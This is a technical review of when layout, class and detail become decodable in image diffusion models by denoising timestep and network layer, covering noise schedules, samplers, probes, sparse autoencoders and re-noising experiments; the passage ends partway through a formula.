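# When semantic content becomes decodable inside image diffusion models, by denoising timestep and network layer

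## Background: denoising steps, network blocks and ways of reading activations

An image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model with public weights, works this way. The same network runs at every step, often 15 to 50 times per picture and 1000 times in the original design. Each run produces large arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations, in which the picture's content develops. Layout (which objects or regions occupy which parts of the image), object category, style and fine detail may become readable at different steps or in different parts of the network. Determining when and where each becomes readable requires knowing what a step number measures and what counts as reading.

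### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training begins with clean images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later models largely kept. They mix a clean image x_0 with random Gaussian noise eps:

x_t = sqrt(abar_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 − abar_t) eps

The timestep t indexes the noise level. It runs from 1 to 1000 in their work, and a higher t means more noise. The number abar_t sets how much of the picture survives, and falls from close to 1 at low t to close to 0 at the highest t. It is the product abar_t = (1 − beta_1)(1 − beta_2)…(1 − beta_t), where beta_1, beta_2 and so on are small noise variances. Because adding Gaussian noise to Gaussian noise gives Gaussian noise, the formula can produce the noisy picture at any t directly, without simulating the levels in between.

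In each training update, the program picks an image, a timestep t and a noise sample at random. It mixes the image and noise in proportions set by t to form x_t, then feeds x_t to the network, with t as an extra input vector. The network outputs a guess of the noise, eps_theta(x_t, t), and the program adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error between the guess and the actual noise. The network uses the same weights at every timestep, so any difference between two timesteps comes from its inputs.

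A guess of the noise is also a guess of the picture, since the mixing formula rearranges to

xhat_0 = (x_t − sqrt(1 − abar_t) eps_theta(x_t, t)) / sqrt(abar_t)

What kind of guess is it? The best answer under squared error is an average, a standard result that *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) restates for this setting. A perfectly trained network therefore outputs the posterior mean, E[x_0 | x_t]: the average of all clean images consistent with the noisy one, each weighted by its probability. A real network approximates it. Tweedie's formula ties this average to the probability density p_t of noisy images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, write it for the simpler mixture x_t = x_0 + sigma_t eps as

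E[x_0 | x_t] = x_t + sigma_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)

The gradient on the right, called the score, points toward more probable images. Predicting the noise, predicting the clean image and estimating the score are therefore equivalent tasks.

Averages of pictures are blurry. If a noisy input fits equally well with a dog on the left and a dog on the right, the posterior mean shows a faint smear on both sides, which matches neither picture. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the blurry output of variational autoencoders, an older kind of image generator, to the same averaging over incompatible images. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out the extreme case, in which an ideal network that receives pure noise returns the mean of all images fitting the prompt, whatever the noise.

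### Sampling with and without fresh noise

Generation, or the reverse process, starts from pure noise x_T and works down. At each step the sampler computes xhat_0, then mixes some noise back in to reach a lower noise level s. Early steps are those near the start, where noise is high, and late steps are those near the finished image. (Some papers use the two words the other way round.) Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found one update rule that covers a whole family of samplers. In the notation above (their alpha_t is what Ho and colleagues call abar_t), it reads

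x_s = sqrt(abar_s) xhat_0 + sqrt(1 − abar_s − sigma²) eps_theta(x_t, t) + sigma z

where z is newly drawn noise and sigma controls how much of it goes in. Setting sigma² = (1 − abar_s)/(1 − abar_t) × (1 − abar_t/abar_s) gives back the sampler of Ho and colleagues, usually called DDPM, which injects fresh randomness at every step except the last. Setting sigma to zero gives DDIM. It has no randomness after the start: with the network, the prompt and the list of timesteps held constant, the starting noise alone fixes the picture.

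One starting noise can lead to very different pictures under DDPM. Song and colleagues found that DDIM runs from the same starting noise shared most high-level features, whether they took 20 steps or 1000, and differed mainly in small details. DDIM also works with large jumps between timesteps, so a network with 1000 noise levels can produce a picture in 50 passes or fewer.

### What a timestep measures

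The amount of noise at timestep t depends on the schedule, the list of betas. Ho and colleagues increased beta linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1000 steps. With this schedule, at t = 200 the picture has weight 0.81 in the noisy input and the noise has weight 0.58. At t = 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, so inputs in the second half of the range look like static to a person.

Other models use other schedules. Stable Diffusion has its own, and a third common choice follows a cosine curve. The definitions that Lin and colleagues list give these values of abar_t:

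| Timestep t | Linear | Stable Diffusion | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 1000 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | 0.000000002 |

A model with a cosine noise schedule receives about as much noise at t = 500 as one with a linear schedule does at t = 260. So a property that peaks at t = 200 in one model won't necessarily peak at t = 200 in another. It is safer to compare models by abar_t or by the signal-to-noise ratio, abar_t / (1 − abar_t).

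Stable Diffusion's training schedule never completely erases the image. At t = 1000 (the bottom row), the image still has weight 0.068, enough to leak coarse information such as the average of each channel. Generation, however, starts from pure noise, which differs slightly from the training inputs. Lin and colleagues think this mismatch is why Stable Diffusion tends to produce images of medium brightness, even for a prompt like "solid black". They also found that the official DDIM code does not start at t = 1000. With ten steps it visits t = 901, 801 and so on down to 1, so "the first step" is ambiguous unless the timestep is given.

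Some papers mark denoising time differently. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) uses a scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) numbers its 15 sampling steps from the noisy end, so its step 5 comes a third of the way through a run and does not correspond to t = 5.

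### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

Many of these models add and remove noise in a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than in its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into this smaller array and a decoder that expands it again. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder shrinks each side eightfold, so a 256 by 256 colour image becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position. The formulas above still hold, with x_0 now standing for the clean latent, but viewing a posterior mean as an image requires passing it through the decoder first.

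The denoising network in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the array of activations in stages, so that each remaining position covers a larger part of the picture. The coarsest stage, in the middle, is the bottleneck. The second half enlarges the array again. Skip connections carry activations from each stage of the first half to the matching stage of the second, which lets fine spatial detail bypass the bottleneck. A block is one processing unit, and its depth is its position from input to output. The U-Net that Ho and colleagues built for 32 by 32 images has four resolutions, down to 4 by 4, with two convolutional blocks at each (convolutions combine neighbouring positions). It also has self-attention layers, which combine information from all positions, at the 16 by 16 resolution.

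Stable Diffusion places attention at three resolution levels, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes, and Chen and colleagues count 16 self-attention layers in its first version. Tinaz and colleagues read activations from three attention blocks: the bottleneck (which they call mid_block) and its nearest neighbours on the way down (down_block) and on the way up (up_block).

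A text prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt y into a list of vectors tau(y), roughly one per word. At each layer, the image activations phi(z_t), where z_t is the noisy latent, supply the queries and the text supplies keys and values:

Q = W_Q phi(z_t), K = W_K tau(y), V = W_V tau(y)

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each image position, the softmax converts the position's match with each word into weights that sum to 1 (d is the length of a query vector). The position then receives a mixture of the words' value vectors, combined using these weights. A position whose query matches "apple" most strongly takes most of its text information from "apple", which links the word to that part of the image.

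Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, or DiT. It cuts the latent into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. With patches of 2 by 2, a 32 by 32 latent yields 256 tokens. These pass through a stack of identical blocks, 28 in the largest model, each combining self-attention with a small network that processes each token separately. A final linear layer turns the tokens back into a noise prediction. The timestep and the class label enter through adaptive layer normalisation, in which the model computes scale and shift values from them and applies the same values to every token. This conditioning can therefore influence what the image contains, but it cannot by itself specify where in the image that content appears.

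To take text input, *PixArt-α* adds cross-attention to the transformer, while MMDiT gives text and image tokens separate weights and lets them attend to each other in a joint layer. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes both designs and treats transformers as the successor to the U-Net in advanced models. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) covers both U-Nets and transformers among the architectures of modern image and video synthesis.

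In a U-Net, resolution changes with depth, so a difference between two blocks could come from either. In a diffusion transformer, the resolution stays the same from the first block to the last.

Most samplers that follow a prompt also use classifier-free guidance. At each step the network runs once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler uses eps_theta(x_t, ∅) + s (eps_theta(x_t, c) − eps_theta(x_t, ∅)) as its noise prediction. A scale s of 1 gives ordinary sampling with the prompt, and larger values strengthen the prompt's effect.

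### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that takes a network's activations as input and predicts some property, such as object class or depth. The network itself stays frozen. For a whole-image label, a common form averages the activation h over all positions and computes

p = softmax(W h + b)

with W and b the only trainable parts. For a property that varies across the picture, the probe works position by position. Chen and colleagues apply one weight matrix W at every position of a self-attention layer's output, then enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image. To separate a foreground object from its background, W produces two scores per position, which a softmax turns into probabilities. To estimate depth, W produces a single number. They train a separate probe for every layer and every step, which allows a comparison across both.

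Using a linear probe limits how much computation the probe itself can do. A large nonlinear probe might compute the property from information that the network never organised in that way. Even a linear probe can fit accidental patterns when activation vectors are long and examples are few, so Chen and colleagues also train probes on a network with random, untrained weights. Only the margin over that baseline can be attributed to training. "Decodable" here means that a stated kind of probe can predict the property on held-out data better than chance.

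Probing requires the researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The TopK version that Tinaz and colleagues use takes an activation x with d entries and computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (x − b)))

xhat = W_dec z + b

Here ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest. The code z has many more entries than x, and training adjusts the weights so that xhat comes close to x. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary direction, and the matching entry of z is its strength. The design is based on the superposition hypothesis, that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is possible because only a few concepts are active at once.

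Tinaz and colleagues encode each image position separately, so every sparse feature has a map of where in the image it is active. Their autoencoder takes as input the update that an attention block makes, which is the block's output minus its input. The features in the resulting dictionary have no names, so someone has to label them afterwards, for instance by checking which objects occupy the regions where a feature is active. A wrong label can make a good dictionary look incoherent.

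### Scores

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the probe gives the correct class the highest score. Random guessing among 1000 equally common classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

Two scores compare a predicted region A with a true region B. Intersection over union (IoU) is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, and studies with several classes often report its average across classes, the mean IoU. The Dice coefficient is 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|). Both run from 0 to 1 but can give different values for the same overlap. For example, two regions of 100 pixels that share 50 have an IoU of 0.33 and a Dice score of 0.50. The right baseline is above zero, because a probe can score above zero without locating the object. If the object fills 30 per cent of the picture, marking every pixel as object gives an IoU of 0.30 and a Dice score of 0.46.

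Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures error in predictions of continuous quantities such as depth. It is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth, and lower is better. It has the same units as the predicted quantity, so RMSE values from studies with different depth scales cannot be compared.

### Two ways of collecting activations

In the first design, the experimenter takes a labelled photograph, picks a timestep t, mixes in noise by the formula for x_t, runs the network once and stores the activations. Repeating this over many photographs and timesteps gives a curve of probe accuracy against noise level. Li and colleagues use this design for both classification and segmentation. It is convenient because it uses real labels, which people assigned to the clean photographs. But the network doesn't generate an image in this design, since each x_t is a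 separately noised copy of an existing photograph.

In a recorded generation run, the sampler starts from pure noise and the experimenter stores activations at each step of interest until the picture is finished. With guidance on, each step produces two sets of activations, one with the prompt and one without, and Tinaz and colleagues save both. The label can only come from the finished picture, which nobody has annotated, so other models must produce it. Chen and colleagues use one network to outline the most prominent object and another to estimate relative depth. The probe then uses activations from partway through the run to predict those networks' outputs for the finished picture. Errors in the labelling models limit how accurate any probe can appear, and badly distorted pictures may have no sensible label.

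The two designs produce different curves, partly because a noised photograph still contains a trace of the labelled image, while a generation run starts with a prompt and no image.

### Four questions about timing

People who ask when content "appears" in a diffusion model may mean any of four things.

Under DDIM, the starting noise and the prompt determine the content of the image before the first step. DDPM adds fresh noise during the run, so some of the content can be determined later. To test what is already determined at x_t, one can stop a run there, finish it several times with different fresh noise, and see what all the resulting images have in common. Ho and colleagues did this with generated faces and concluded that x_750 already encodes attributes such as hair colour and pose. On their schedule, the picture has a weight of only about 0.06 at that noise level, and a viewer could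 not make out a face.

To find when the content becomes visible in the posterior mean, xhat_0, one can decode xhat_0 and look at the resulting image or run an ordinary object detector on it.

A probe may be able to decode the dog's position before anything is visible. If the noisy input favours the left side by 60 to 40, the posterior mean is still a smear on both sides. But a probe that always predicts "left" for such inputs will be right more often than chance, and its score averaged over hundreds of pictures will reflect this. That success would not show that the run had determined the dog's position, since under DDPM 40% of runs continued from such an input would still put the dog on the right.

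Intervention experiments test whether content can still be changed by altering activations in the middle of a run and letting the sampler continue. An intervention can change even content that was determined from the start, because "determined" only describes what happens without interference. It can also fail where decoding is easiest. In the last steps, a probe may outline every object exactly, but too little noise remains for any edit to move one. Decoding also does not establish that the network uses the decoded information. Chen and colleagues stress that a network may carry information that correlates with its output but has no causal role in producing it. A failed intervention may mean that the content can no longer be changed, but the edit may also have been too weak or made in a block that does not control that property.

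## Theory and re-noising experiments: why coarse content is fixed before detail

Adding noise to an image hides some kinds of content sooner than others. A calculation with two classes shows why, and much of the theory generalises it.

### A two-class example

Suppose every clean image is one of two points, +mu or −mu, equally often. Let m be the length of mu, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation sigma to every entry:

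x = ±mu + sigma eps

Only the part of x that lies along mu helps to tell the classes apart, since the noise in all other directions is the same for both. Along mu, the noisy image lands at m + sigma z for one class and at −m + sigma z for the other, where z is a standard normal number. The best possible rule is to guess by the sign. It fails when the noise carries the point across zero, so

best accuracy = Phi(m / sigma)

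where Phi(a) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below a.

Content that covers a large area has a large m, because differences add up over the image. If mu equals 0.1 at each of 10,000 entries, then m = 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. The same contrast over 100 entries gives m = 1. The table compares these two distinctions, with sigma converted to a timestep on the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues using sigma = sqrt((1 − abar_t) / abar_t).

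| Noise sigma | Timestep (linear schedule) | Coarse distinction, m = 10 | Fine distinction, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 955 | 54% | 50% |
| 10 | about 675 | 84% | 54% |
| 1 | about 260 | nearly 100% | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 27 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

During generation, the noise level falls from the top row of the table to the bottom. At sigma = 10, the coarse distinction is already fairly readable, while accuracy on the fine one is barely above chance. The fine distinction reaches 84% accuracy only when sigma has fallen to 1.

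These figures are an upper limit for anything that reads a noised photograph, whether a linear probe, a large classifier or a person. The limit also applies to the denoising network's layers, which receive only x_t and t and cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed. A network that also receives a prompt can get the category from the prompt. The same limit applies to an unguided DDPM run with an ideal network, because x_t and the finished image then have the same joint distribution as a noised photograph and its original. It doesn't apply to DDIM, where a powerful enough model could work out the finished image from x_t at any step.

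The posterior mean in this example is mu × tanh(mu·x / sigma²). For the fine distinction at sigma = 10, the tanh factor is typically below 0.1 in magnitude, so the network's best guess shows almost none of the contrast between the classes. At sigma = 1, the factor is typically around 0.8 in magnitude, and the contrast is clear.

### Critical windows and speciation

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, model image data as a mixture of clusters at different distances, with brown cats closer to other cats than to cars. They take images from a small group, such as brown cats, add noise for a time t, and run an ideal sampler back to a clean image. The sampler produces brown cats again when t is small, but may produce anything in the dataset when t is large. In between, there can be a range of t, called a critical window, in which it produces cats of every colour. When a generation run passes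 through this window, the image will be a cat, but its colour is not yet determined.

Two conditions bound the window. The noise must be strong enough to blur brown cats into cats in general, which sets the lower end, T_lower. It must also be weak enough that no cluster of cats overlaps much with a cluster of anything else, which sets the upper end, T_upper. For Gaussian clusters of unit variance, Li and Chen derive

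T_lower = ln w + ln(1/ε)

T_upper = ln Δ − ln 4 − (a correction of log-log size)

w is the largest distance between a cluster centre in the starting group and one in the target group, Δ is the smallest distance from the target group to anything outside it, and ε is the tolerated error. In the forward process, the noise-to-image ratio sigma is about e^t when t is large, so an end point at the logarithm of a distance corresponds to a noise level proportional to that distance, as in Phi(m / sigma).

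The test case has four clusters on a line, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. For the left-hand pair, w is 200 and Δ is 29,800. With ε = 0.1, the formulas give a window from about t = 7.6 to t = 8.2. In the simulation, points from one left-hand cluster that were noised to a time within this window and then denoised ended up in either of the two left-hand clusters. With more noise, they ended up in all four. If the clusters are nested several levels deep, they have a sequence of such windows, and the sampler in effect narrows the choice one level at a time.

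Li and Chen also tried this on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of a car in a street, noised each to between step 350 and step 490 of 500, and denoised it. They then checked the background, car size and colour intensity using CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Agreement with the original background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490, and agreement on the car's size fell by 15% between steps 470 and 490. Colour intensity changed less sharply, between steps 450 and 470. Generation would therefore fix background and size first, while the image is still mostly noise, and colour a little later. In 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, noised on a 100-step scale, agreement on apparent gender fell from over 80% to roughly 50% between steps 80 and 84.

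The theorems apply only to well-separated groups, and many visual properties don't divide into such groups. An orange car should turn red or yellow after less noise than it takes to turn purple, and Li and Chen note that no critical window describes this gradual change.

Other researchers reached the same threshold with tools from statistical physics. By Li and Chen's account, Biroli and colleagues (2024) analysed a mixture of two spherical Gaussians and gave the name speciation to the point where a run begins to specialise in one of them. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) looked instead for the point where an undecided path loses its stability, which they call symmetry breaking. The two-class example shows this in one line. At a small distance u from the midpoint, along mu, the score is

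−u / sigma² + (m / sigma²) tanh(m u / sigma²) ≈ (m² − sigma²) u / sigma⁴

While sigma is larger than m, the score points toward the midpoint between the two classes, so the sampler keeps returning to a blend of them. Once sigma drops below m, the score near the midpoint points away from it, and any small lean toward one class grows. This change happens at sigma = 10 for the coarse distinction and at sigma = 1 for the fine one.

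Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, place speciation where the ratio

lambda = (distance between class centres)² / (noise variance + variance within each class)

is of order 1, with distances and variances measured in the noisy image. In the two-class example lambda is 4m² / sigma². It equals 1 at sigma = 2m, where the best accuracy is 69%, and 4 at sigma = m, where the midpoint loses its stability and the best accuracy is 84%. So the definitions agree on a region of noise levels but not on a particular step.

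How abrupt speciation looks also depends on the time axis. Handke and colleagues find that, as the number of image entries grows, the transition sharpens relative to its own time scale in a process that shrinks the image while adding noise, but stays spread out in one that only adds noise. They say the practical significance of this difference is unclear. The difference disappears when the transition is plotted against the logarithm of the noise-to-image ratio, because lambda is the same function of that ratio in both processes.

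### Why noise hides fine detail first

In photographs, these distances are linked to spatial scale because power falls steeply as spatial frequency rises, roughly as a power law. White noise has equal power at every frequency, so a little noise hides fine detail, while broad shading lasts much longer. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) traces this argument to Rissanen and colleagues (2022) and to Wang and Vastola (2023).

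Take a single frequency whose strength varies across images with variance S, and treat it as Gaussian. Given a noisy value y, the posterior mean is

y × S / (S + sigma²)

The posterior mean leaves frequencies with power S far above sigma² almost unchanged and almost removes those with S far below it. It is therefore a low-pass filtered picture, with its cut-off where S = sigma². If power falls as 1/f², the cut-off frequency is proportional to 1/sigma, so halving sigma doubles it.

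This suggests that layout is fixed before texture. It doesn't show when the object's category is fixed, because a category doesn't correspond to a single frequency band. For example, two animals may have the same broad shading but different ears.

### Noising a photograph and denoising it again

To find out when category is fixed, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to real photographs and had a diffusion model restore them (*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*). The model generates 256 by 256 ImageNet pictures without a class label, so its only information about each photograph was the noisy image. They noised each photograph up to a timestep t between 0 and 1000, then ran the stochastic sampler from t down to a clean picture.

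Light noising changed only small details, such as a leopard's eyes. Past a certain noise level, denoising produced a picture of something else, often reusing parts of the original. One leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and after more noise a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another series, the armrests of a sofa took the shape of a car's headlights.

To measure this, they passed 10,000 photographs, ten from each class, and their restored versions through ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and compared each pair's activations at every layer by cosine similarity. Early layers respond to local features such as edges and textures, while the final outputs (the logits) represent the class. Early-layer similarity began to fall at low t and declined smoothly. Logit similarity stayed high at first, then dropped sharply around t = 500, where the noisy input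 already looks like static to a person.

The curves also cross, so the restored picture resembles the original most in its class below the threshold and most in its low-level features above it. Three other classifiers, all ResNets, gave the same pattern. This contradicts one conclusion Ho and colleagues drew from individual images, that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. During generation, the class is settled over a fairly narrow range of steps, while small features settle gradually, and some are partly in place before the class is. Coarse content therefore tends to be fixed before detail, but the order is not strict.

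The location of the drop is more certain than its sharpness. The plot shows cosine similarity, not the percentage of pictures that kept their class, and each value marks where the distribution over the 10,000 photographs peaks. That peak can jump when pictures that changed class start to outnumber those that kept it, even if their share grows slowly.

The *Probing* study offers a second measurement that doesn't rely on a classifier's logits. Sclocchi and colleagues divided each picture into 7 by 7 patches, described every patch by its CLIP activations, and noised and denoised 344 photographs 128 times each with another ImageNet model. They then checked which patches changed together. A statistic called susceptibility, the sum of the correlations over all pairs of patches divided by the sum of each patch's correlation with itself, estimates the size of the blocks that change as one. It peaked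 at 0.6 to 0.7 of the full noising time, which they identify with the class transition. (The two models' noise schedules may differ, so this figure need not conflict with the t = 500 of the first experiment.)

A control experiment that bears directly on the frequency argument used a random field with a power-law spectrum but no objects or parts. The distance over which changes were correlated kept growing up to the highest noise level, so a steep spectrum alone does not produce a peak at an intermediate noise level.

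### A model with parts inside parts

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart use a toy dataset called the random hierarchy model to explain why the class flips within a narrow range while small features fade slowly. A class label expands into a short string of symbols, each of which expands into another string, and so on for L levels, much as a leopard consists of a head and paws, and the head of eyes and ears. The bottom row of symbols represents the pixels. Every symbol comes from an alphabet of v symbols and has k alternative expansions, each of length s, chosen at random when the dataset is set up. No two symbols share an expansion.

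Denoising such data means working out the hidden symbols from a corrupted bottom row. Because the structure is a tree, an algorithm called belief propagation solves this exactly. It passes probabilities up the tree from the bottom row and then back down. Let p be the probability that it gives to the correct symbol at one level. Averaged over the random rules, the probability one level up is

p' = [p^s + f c (1 − p^s)] / [p^s + f (1 − p^s)]

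where f is the fraction of all possible strings that the rules allow, about k / v^(s−1), and c = (k − 1)/(kv − 1) is small. When s × f is below 1, this map has a tipping point. Above it, neighbouring symbols correct one another's errors and p climbs toward 1 from level to level. Below it, errors multiply and p sinks to chance.

One of their settings has v = 32, k = 8, s = 2 and L = 10, which puts the tipping point at about 0.29. If the bottom row starts at p = 0.35, applying the formula ten times gives a probability of 0.97 for the correct class. If it starts at 0.25, the result is 0.03, which is chance level (1 in 32). A small difference in noise at the bottom therefore determines whether the class is recoverable. The bottom symbols have no such sharp threshold, because each one keeps some direct evidence about itself. When Sclocchi and colleagues trained a classifier on a smaller version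 of this dataset and repeated the re-noising experiment, its layers reproduced the crossing curves.

Data made of plain clusters does not reproduce these results. Sclocchi and colleagues also tested the two-class case, with 1,024 dimensions and a six-layer classifier. The curve for the logits dropped at about 0.6 of the noising time, but the curves for the hidden layers dropped with it and none crossed. The two-class example can therefore explain a threshold, but not the reuse of a leopard's spots in a butterfly, which requires data made of parts.

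### Measuring when the class is settled

The re-noising experiments compare finished pictures. One can also estimate directly how uncertain the class still is at each noise level, as Handke, Koulischer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, did. Their measure is the class-conditional entropy

H(c | x_t) = −E[ Σ_k P(c_k | x_t) log₂ P(c_k | x_t) ]

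The conditional entropy of the class given x_t is the number of bits still missing about the class after making the best possible use of x_t. In the two-class example, identifying the class takes one bit. The noisy image provides just under half a bit when sigma = m, and less than a hundredth of a bit when sigma = 10m.

Nobody has the exact class probabilities for real photographs, so the estimate comes from the diffusion model itself. At each step of a run, they compare two predictions of the next, slightly cleaner image. One prediction uses the class label and the other doesn't:

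log P(c | x_t) = log P(c | x_{t+1}) + [ ‖x_t − pred(x_{t+1})‖² − ‖x_t − pred(x_{t+1}, c)‖² ] / (2 s_t²)

with s_t the size of the fresh noise at that step. If the label improved the prediction, the class becomes more probable. Averaging over many runs gives the entropy, and its slope shows how much is being decided at each noise level.

The slope should peak at an intermediate noise level. The 2026 paper derives it as a sum over pairs of classes, where each term is the probability left for the wrong class times the squared difference between the two classes' scores. The terms are small under heavy noise, because the classes have nearly the same score, and under light noise, because the wrong class has almost no probability left.

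On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the 2025 study found that most of the class information appears in a middle interval of denoising. Before that, the model's predictions stay near the average of the data. Dissimilar pairs of classes separated first, with the slope for deer against car peaking at a higher noise level than the slopes for more similar pairs.

In 2026, Handke and colleagues moved to EDM2-XS, a model trained on 512 by 512 ImageNet pictures, and measured each class against all the rest. Treating the class and the rest as equally likely changed the shape of the curves but barely moved the window. Most classes had a single peak in a common, intermediate noise range. Tiger shark was resolved at higher noise and over a broader range, and paintbrush at much lower noise. The decoded guesses explain the difference, since a shark in open water can be identified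 from overall colour and shape, while identifying a paintbrush depends on fine structure.

Classifier-free guidance moves these windows toward the start of the run, so timings from guided and unguided runs are not interchangeable. Guidance throughout the run shifted class information strongly to high noise levels. Guidance only at sigma between 0.93 and 5.28 had a similar effect, making the decision earlier for most classes. Guidance between 0.27 and 1.50 changed much less, because the class was mostly settled before the noise fell that far. The shift was large for tiger shark, whose window overlaps the guided range, and nearly absent for classes resolved at low noise.

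Text-to-image models make it possible to study details finer than an image's class. Using Stable Diffusion 1.5, Handke and colleagues compared the prompt "A wooden chair" with versions that added one attribute, and tracked how long each pair remained hard to tell apart during denoising. Prompts that added blue walls or a black-and-white look became distinguishable from the plain prompt at high noise. The prompt with a window became distinguishable later, and the one with a cat later still. Prompts about a sports car and an orange cat showed the same kind of order, with snow becoming distinguishable before a hat. The chair prompts also showed this kind of order in the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

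The method relies on the model's predictions at each noise level, so consistent errors in them would distort the curves. It also assumes that the added words change only the intended attribute. In one run the model left out the cat, and a curve from such runs does not measure when cats appear.

### Distances in the data, and depth in the network

In all these results, "coarse" means far apart in the data relative to the noise, which doesn't always match what people regard as basic. In the chair pictures, the colour of the walls was settled early, before the window, but in Li and Chen's car pictures, colour intensity was settled after background and size. Blue walls change a larger part of the image than the colour of a car does. Whether colour comes first therefore depends on how much of the picture it covers. In a latent diffusion model, the relevant distances are between compressed latents,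 which can differ from distances between pixels.

The ceiling can only rise as the noise falls, but the accuracy of a probe on real activations does not have to rise with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues' low-rank Gaussian model, for instance, predicts that probe accuracy peaks at an intermediate noise level. An ideal denoiser also has no blocks, so none of these thresholds depends on depth. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart note that the U-Net resembles belief propagation, in that its two halves correspond to the passes up and down the tree and its skip connections link them. They leave open for future work whether a trained U-Net computes anything like this. Locating the class in a particular block requires measuring the activations.

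## Linear probes on photographs with added noise

A linear probe on a denoising network's activations often classifies a slightly noisy photograph more accurately than a clean one, even though noise can only remove information about the photograph's class. The probe's accuracy falls only as the noise grows further. Much of the research on these probes tries to explain or exploit the initial improvement.

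### The procedure

For each block and timestep, the experimenter adds that timestep's level of noise to a set of labelled photographs, runs the frozen network once on each, and averages the block's activations over all positions. The experimenter then trains a new linear classifier to predict the labels from these averages. Its accuracy on held-out photographs gives one point on a curve of accuracy against noise.

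Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026), in *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, followed this procedure on microscope images of plankton. They trained a classifier on the activations from each combination of 12 places in a U-Net and nine timesteps between 1 and 600, for a total of 108 classifiers. The best of 108 will score well partly by luck, so they chose the best combination on a validation set and reported its accuracy on separate test images.

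Because a separate classifier is trained for each timestep, a curve of accuracy across timesteps doesn't show whether the same direction in the activations encodes the class at all noise levels.

Baranchuk and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, had used this approach for segmentation. They trained small nonlinear networks to label each pixel from a U-Net's activations, using datasets that each held a single kind of image, such as faces. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*, extended it to classification with many categories. They measured probe accuracy over a grid of layers and noise levels in U-Nets trained to generate CIFAR-10 images without labels. Accuracy rose to a single peak at a small noise level, where the better of two networks exceeded 95%.

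Xiang and colleagues' best result on CIFAR-10 was 95.9%, comparable to methods designed specifically for learning representations. Their best on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, was 50.0%. Both figures are the highest in the grid, so they give a slightly favorable picture of the results. They saw no obvious difference between drawing the noise at random and adding it by a deterministic procedure.

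### A small rise and a long fall

Li and colleagues measured how the accuracy of linear probes on CIFAR-10 changes with noise, using the best layer at each noise level. Test accuracy was 93.7% at sigma = 0.008, where sigma is the ratio of noise to image. It peaked at 95.2% at sigma = 0.06, or about t = 15 on the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, then fell to 85.3% at sigma = 0.585 and 56.2% at sigma = 1.923.

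Linear probes on a diffusion transformer were also most accurate at an intermediate noise level on miniImageNet, which has 100 classes. Accuracy was 73.5% at sigma = 0.01, 76.1% at 0.205, 49.3% at 1.234 and 7.8% at 6.135. Face segmentation performance, measured with nonlinear probes like those of Baranchuk and colleagues, also peaked at an intermediate noise level.

The rise was 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on miniImageNet, far less than the fall that followed. It was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 32.2% at sigma = 0.008 to 42.1% at 0.585. The fall is roughly what one would expect from the loss of information in the input. Noise adds no information about the class, so the rise must occur because the activations at moderate noise hold the class in a form that a linear probe can use more easily.

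### Why an ideal denoiser produces a peak

Li and colleagues explain the rise with a model of the data in which each of K classes varies mainly along its own few directions. An image of class k is

x_0 = U_k a + delta V_k e

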